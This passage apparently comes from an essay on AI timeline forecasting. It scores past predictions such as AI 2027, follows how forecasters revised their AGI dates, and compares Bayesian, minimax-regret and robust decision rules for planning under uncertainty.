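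Todd also reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though formal validation could take years. If the proof stands, the median was about 28 years too late. That alone doesn't show the median was unreasonable, since a careful forecaster with the same median might still have given a 5% chance of a solution by 2026. Todd had himself given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

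The annual State of AI Report has the longest run of graded predictions. It has scored 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate gives some indication of how bold the predictions were, but nobody can tell whether the forecasters were overconfident because they didn't attach a probability to each prediction.

### Grading *AI 2027*

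*AI 2027* gave quantities and dates for almost every quarter, so its authors can measure how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company at $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months instead of two, which is a pace of roughly a third.

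The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, based on 15 quantitative predictions. By mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only a fifth as much as predicted, while OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, so the authors averaged within categories first. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins in early 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace it would begin around December 2027, and at 84% around May. There is also some doubt about what the scenario predicted for time horizons. The 80% time horizon was moving at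 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times when measured against the curve they had published, which contained an error.

In August Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. Part of the rise may come from dropping the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which reality had lagged badly. Their worst error was on how much the public would care about AI. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. The scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

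*AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, mostly erred by predicting somewhat too much progress, while nearly everyone else predicted too little. The November evidence is mixed, since METR's findings at Anthropic put actual progress ahead of the scenario and Naam's data on real tasks put it far behind. The scenario's self-assessment is public and detailed, but its result depends largely on the choice of measures.

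### How three forecasters moved their dates

Revisions to forecasts are a second kind of record, available before any milestone arrives. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland have stated over the years. The table uses their own strict definition of "AGI", an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April figures come from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who said their AGI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

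| When stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (Lifland), January 2025 (Kokotajlo) | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland), August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
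| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because the milestone is different, and the August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Until August, the team had not settled whether its dates assumed this.

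*The Guardian* and other newspapers made the 2025 delay look larger than it was by comparing a later median with the year judged most likely when *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 at that time.

Some of that delay also came simply from time passing without AGI. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 has a median of mid-2027, with the wide lognormal spread used earlier (a factor of four either way). If a year passes with no AGI and no other news, she must rule out the dates that have passed, and her median moves to about April 2028. This effect accounts for roughly nine months of the nearly three and a half years that Kokotajlo's median slipped between January 2025 and January 2026.

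Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has steadily shortened his AGI timeline over the past year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he said around 2030 or possibly sooner, and later in the year he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* two to three years. He attaches no probabilities to these ranges, so we can't tell whether they are medians or the earliest dates he considers plausible. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, which is a legitimate aim but makes the dates harder to read as forecasts.

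### How much should a forecast move?

Frequent revision can mean that a forecaster is learning, or that she overreacts to every product launch. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) proposed a way to tell the difference in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. It needs a sequence of probabilities $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_T$ for one fixed event. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster the two must match on average:

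$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

The equation follows from the point made about Lifland's November revision, that a rational forecaster expects her later probabilities to average her present one.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, and a test result next month will take her to 60% with probability one third or to 15% with probability two thirds. Her average forecast after the test is still 30%, and the expected squared change is $\frac13(0.30)^2 + \frac23(0.15)^2 = 0.045$. Her uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$, is 0.21 now and will be 0.24 or about 0.13 afterwards. That averages 0.165, so the expected fall is also 0.045. By the time the question is resolved, her uncertainty must fall from 0.21 to zero, so her squared changes should add up to 0.21 on average, which is equivalent to 21 revisions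 of ten percentage points each. A forecaster whose total is repeatedly much higher is overreacting, while one whose total is much lower is ignoring evidence until the answer is obvious.

AI forecasters rarely publish the repeated probabilities for a fixed date that the test needs. Kokotajlo's page has two early ones, 30% in 2018 and 40% in 2020 for human-level AI by 2040, but they used differently named milestones. If we assume the same lognormal spread throughout, his medians imply probabilities of AGI by the end of 2030 of about 79%, 70%, 58%, 54%, 50% and 64% for the six dates in the table. His movement is 0.045, but his uncertainty rose by 0.065 instead of falling, which leaves a gap of 0.11 in the direction of overreaction. With steps of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 in either direction. For Lifland, the same method gives movement of 0.024 and a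 fall in uncertainty of 0.017, a close match.

This is too little evidence to fault either forecaster. Both series depend on an assumed spread, and they aren't independent tests, because the two men work together and responded to the same evidence. One more revision could also change the result. If Kokotajlo's November revision put his probability at 85%, his gap would shrink to about 0.05. The test could be much more informative if several dozen forecasters published probabilities for the same few fixed dates every quarter, without changing the milestone's definition.

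Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved earlier over five years, whichever definition of AGI they use. Long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly, because a forecaster who can foresee her next revision should already have made it. The benchmark forecasts were mostly too low, which fits this explanation. But the same pattern would also appear if forecasters had reacted properly and AI had progressed faster than they expected several times.

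### From one-year questions to AGI

If accuracy on next year's test scores carried over to AGI, a planner could find the best short-range forecasters and adopt their dates. Two data sets bear on this, and neither is encouraging. In the Persuasion Tournament, the correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about long-term risk was close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder forecasts of benchmark scores than those who expected it later, yet the two groups ended up about equally accurate. (The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.)

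Epoch AI's post suggests one reason, which is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Lifland, whose AGI median was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ in large part over how well benchmarks track progress towards machines that can do everything, and resolving more benchmark questions won't settle that.

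The choice of questions is another reason for caution. People write forecasting questions about tests that are currently hard and have a clear score, and developers can train their models to pass such tests. Todd forecast that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026. But he and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. If we used the FrontierMath miss to correct the forecast date of full automation, we would be assuming that economic change keeps pace with benchmark scores.

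Forecasters can learn from their mistakes on questions that resolve soon. Todd identified two of his own. He had predicted a rate of progress between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and he had underestimated how quickly a low score can climb when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is the same step as going from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate. No one can correct a forecast of AGI in this way until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes.

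The first such test of a company's forecast is close, because Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the prediction more exactly and put its chance of coming true at about 6%. If no such AI appears by then, that outcome will have been 94% likely under the 6% forecast and 70% likely under a forecast of 30%, so it would favour the 6% forecast by a factor of only 1.3. It would take about eight independent results like that to favour one forecaster over the other by ten to one.

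The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09, which would barely distinguish the two groups.

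## Whether a wide probability distribution is enough

If the record can't show whose dates to trust, a planner could spread her probability over every date that well-informed people find credible. Many researchers think this solves the problem, since a wide enough distribution can express any amount of doubt. Others object that nobody has good grounds for the probabilities in even a wide distribution. The dispute matters to a planner only when the two views lead to different plans.

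### The case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for a wide distribution. He thinks most people should hold neither short nor long timelines, because lasting disagreement among experts makes a narrow range unreasonable. When two equally careful and informed people disagree, each should expect the other's judgment to be better about half the time. Someone who is sure that AI will transform the world within three years must think that nearly all the peers who disagree are wrong, without any evidence that she is the better judge. Many of those peers also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb she cannot assess.

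Even forecasters known for early dates are less certain than the headlines suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

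Ord's own distribution is wider. He forecasts transformative AI, by which he loosely means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Even a distribution this wide gives planners a number they can use, because he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

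He warns officials against picking a convenient date inside the range and planning only for that. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt. Officials also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until AI arrives, when only crude responses will be left.

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far and neglected work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field. A book needs about five years to have an effect, so a one-in-five chance that AI arrives first still leaves 80% of its expected value. The world would also be different if AI arrived late,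 perhaps with other companies in the lead and a stronger Chinese chip industry, so plans tied to today's politics may lose their value.

### What readers disputed

Several readers accepted the wide distribution but disputed what follows from it. One commenter, who put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The commenter's reasons were that fewer people work on the problem now than will later, that an early transition is more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. The commenter also thought that work aimed at early arrival would mostly stay useful if AI came late. Another reader doubted this, because AI companies have used the possibility of early arrival to justify developing more advanced AI themselves.

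The argument from peers also depends on what the peers publish. The same commenter gave probabilities close to their own view, before adjusting for other people's opinions, to avoid a cascade of deference. If every forecaster moved halfway towards the group's average and published the result, the published spread would halve even though nobody had learned anything. The next reader would mistake this for growing agreement and narrow her own range.

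Others objected that Ord's examples of the milestone could come years apart. They include AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable and AI that has doubled technological progress. Ord agreed that they might, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. If the milestone were the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, forecasters would have to guess how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which hardly matters to someone who needs to know how long she has to prepare. This is a good defence of the milestone as a planning tool, but without a precise definition nobody will be able to score the forecast precisely.

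### Probabilities without grounds

These objections do not challenge the use of probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject probabilities as a basis for public policy, but they were writing about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, not about arrival dates. They hold that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a reliable theory, or by appeal to her own judgement, and they argue that none of these works for extinction. How much of the argument carries over to timelines depends on which question about timelines is being asked.

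Induction needs a reference class, such as the accidents of similar drivers for a car insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor find the proposed substitutes for such a class in the case of extinction by AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, uninformative. For training compute, Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies could serve as the class. The possible classes for AGI point in opposite directions. Every early prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 2012 was wrong, which is a reason to move today's dates later, but most recent forecasts of AI test scores were too low, which is a reason to move them earlier.

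Deduction can produce a sound probability without past cases if the theory is good. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the observed frequency of small impacts. AI has no comparable theory. Discussing timelines, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the assumption that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, and the estimates of how much computation a brain does, are far more tenuous than anything in asteroid modelling. The objection therefore applies in full to Cotra's biological anchors and to much of the AI Futures Model, whose parameters are partly guesses. It is weaker for forecasts of the largest training run of 2028, because observers can already see many of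 the data centres that could host it.

That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress how widely judgements differ. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups differed less on timelines, by a factor of 2.2 on the question about AGI by 2050.

A track record can't show who is right about extinction, because scoring rules barely penalize errors about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives less than 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. This part of the argument doesn't apply to most timeline questions, because their probabilities lie in the middle of the range. If one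 forecaster gives 60% and another 20% to each of a series of independent events, and one of them is right, six or seven outcomes will typically favour the right one by about ten to one, but AGI provides only one outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to legitimacy. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough. They don't object to companies or individuals using such forecasts. The same distinction makes sense for timelines. Someone may reasonably change careers because of Ord's one-in-five estimate, but it is a weaker reason for the state to close a business.

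### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, so it can apply to an event that happens only once. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that are hard to model, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for unique events are useful and can help policy. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which publishes such probabilities. Also, if a risk can't be estimated reliably, nobody can be confident that precautions against it are unnecessary.

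The strongest Bayesian point is that an official who declines to state a probability still has to spend her budget on something, and her choice will make sense only for some probabilities. Suppose a government can fund a fast programme, which improves security and testing at AI companies within two years, or a slow one, which trains researchers and builds institutions over ten. It can also fund half of each. "Early" means that AI arrives within five years, and the payoffs are in arbitrary units.

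| Programme | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Expected value if P(early) = 0.6 | Expected value if P(early) = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | **7.6** | 5.2 | 8 |
| Slow | 0 | 12 | 4.8 | **9.6** | 10 |
| Half of each | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 7.4 | **5** |

If $p$ is the chance of early arrival, the expected values are $4+6p$ for the fast programme, $12-12p$ for the slow one and $8-3p$ for the mix. The fast programme overtakes the slow one when $18p = 8$, or $p \approx 0.44$, so an official who funds it is acting as if early arrival were at least 44% likely. The mix's expected value is always halfway between the other two, so it never exceeds both. At the switch point all three are worth about 6.67.

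Ord's one in five would favour the slow programme here, and the commenter's 50% would favour the fast one (although automated AI research is probably an easier milestone than Ord's). Averaging experts' estimates doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the weights. If one expert says 80% and another 20%, equal weights give 50%, which favours the fast programme. Giving the first expert only a quarter of the weight lowers the average to 35%, which favours the slow one. Ord's argument from peers is a reason to give both experts some weight, but it doesn't determine the weights precisely enough to choose between the programmes.

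The payoffs matter as much as the probability. The commenter claims that early work has more leverage, which would raise the payoff of 10, and that it stays useful later, which would raise the payoff of 4. Doubling either number lowers the switch point to 0.29. Doubling both lowers it to 0.17, and then the fast programme is the better choice even at Ord's one in five. People with identical timelines can therefore disagree about what to do, and their evidence for the payoffs may be no better than their evidence for the dates.

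### Choosing without a probability

Regret is the difference between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same future. The slow programme has a regret of 10 if AI arrives early, and the fast programme has a regret of 8 if AI arrives late. The mix has a regret of 5 if AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late, so its largest regret is the smallest of the three. A planner who follows the minimax-regret rule therefore chooses the mix without assigning a probability to either future. If she can divide the money as she likes, she minimises her largest regret by putting five-ninths into the fast programme, which gives a regret of 4.4 in either future.

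The rule has two drawbacks. It recommends the mix even if early arrival has only a 1% chance, when the expected value is 11.9 for the slow programme and 8.0 for the mix. Its recommendation can also change when an option is added, even if the rule doesn't select that option. Suppose we add a crash programme worth 20 if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late. The largest regrets become 10 for the fast programme, 12 for the crash programme, 15 for the mix and 20 for the slow one. The rule now selects the fast programme instead of the mix, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

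Some choices suggest that people don't need a single probability. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. But when the bet also pays on yellow, most prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No probabilities can justify both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow pays the same in both bets. Ellsberg found that some thoughtful people stuck with their choices after seeing the contradiction.

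A strict Bayesian calls this a mistake. She has no reason to think black more likely than yellow, so she gives each a third and is indifferent between the bets. Others say that the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, from 0 to two-thirds for black. People who judge each bet by its worst case within that range will choose as Ellsberg's respondents did. On that view, Ord's smooth curve is more precise than his evidence supports, just as a single probability for black would be.

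A range also shows when the dispute matters. If the official can say only that the chance of early arrival is between 20% and 60%, the lowest expected value is 5.2 for the fast programme, 4.8 for the slow one and 6.2 for the mix, so the mix is the cautious choice. If the range is 50% to 70%, the fast programme is best throughout, and she doesn't need an exact probability or a special rule. She needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 44%, and evidence may settle that long before it gives a date.

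### When a Bayesian hedges too

The mix looks poor by expected value because the example assumes that half the money produces half the benefit. The first part of a budget often does the most good, since a laboratory will fix its worst security holes first. Suppose that funding half of each programme yields a total benefit of 6 if AI arrives early and 9 if it arrives late, one more than before in each case. The mix then has the highest expected value whenever the chance of early arrival is between 33% and 56%.

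For a smoother version, let $x$ be the share of money that goes to the fast programme, and let benefits grow with the square root of spending. The payoff is $10\sqrt{x}$ if AI arrives early and $4+8\sqrt{1-x}$ if it arrives late, and the best share is

$$x = \frac{1}{1+\left(0.8\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2}$$

The Bayesian puts 78% of the money into the fast programme at $p = 0.6$, half at 0.44 and 9% at 0.2. Mistakes about $p$ also lose less value. At $p = 0.6$ an equal split is worth 8.1 and the best split 8.4, a loss of 0.3 points. With proportional returns, the equal split lost 1.4 points out of 7.6.

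Diminishing returns in the value of the outcome have a similar effect. If an official cares more about going from 0 to 5 than from 5 to 10, she may accept a lower average to avoid the risk of getting zero from the slow programme. If she values each payoff by its square root, the original mix is her best choice at probabilities between about 22% and 47%. Fixed costs have the opposite effect. If a half-funded institute achieves almost nothing, a Bayesian will put all the money into one programme, and the minimax-regret rule may do the same.

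### Lempert's case for robustness

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. He prefers to test a proposed plan on a computer against a very large number of possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. People who disagree about AI timelines may still agree on a plan developed this way. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust when experts and officials are both sure to be surprised.

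*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a climate study that works this way. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They simulated the policies in futures drawn from 1,611 plausible combinations of parameters and measured each policy's regret. Then they mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy in which new technologies get cheaper or better understood as more people adopt them. The combined policy was better where both probabilities were moderate or large. They thus used probabilities at the end, to show who should prefer which policy, much as the example uses the 0.44.

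Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that robustness depends on probabilities its supporters don't acknowledge. Calling a plan robust because it does well in most scenarios in effect gives every scenario some weight. If an analyst lists one early future and three late ones (2035, 2045 and 2060, say), the slow programme does well in three out of four. If she lists three early futures and one late one, the fast programme does. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may be answerable, and they suggest comparing robustness to approval voting, with a plan getting one vote for each future in which it is good enough. With a threshold of 5 points, only the mix gets a vote for both futures in the example. With a threshold of 6, each plan gets one vote, so the choice of threshold can decide the result.

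### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues take a position between Ord's and Lempert's. They use forecasts, but rate each signal by how robust it is.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Compute alone doesn't guarantee capability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and forecasters are a biased sample |
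| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | New architectures or training methods may break them |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and great sensitivity to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | No consensus across disciplines |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate its predictions have been, so the "high" rating for compute doesn't mean that a forecast for 2028 will be close. The "high" rating for the shift towards earlier dates looks generous, because the review also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

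The review calls for forecasters who are independent of AI companies, but the researchers used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of it. They corrected invented citations and overstated claims in the drafts, and found no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction.

Because specific dates rate so low, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and AI planners could do the same for futures that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Judging whether a future is plausible still requires a rough probability. Without one, as the review concedes, the threat of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of precaution, and the costs of premature regulation would be easy to overlook.

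The review separates policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination, while the second includes strict safety requirements in the near term. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a military plan meant to work whatever course AGI takes. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. But resilience would probably not be enough if the first country to reach AGI gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage, so even this plan depends on a judgement about which futures are likely.

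Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. If the 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, as it has recently, it would reach three working weeks in about February 2027, up from one for GPT-6 Astra. They warn against making the response automatic, since AI has passed many striking thresholds without much change in policy. For security, they want planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do more harm than building testing capacity too soon. Labour policy can respond to observed job losses, but governments need years to set up the retraining and insurance schemes it would rely on. On the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.
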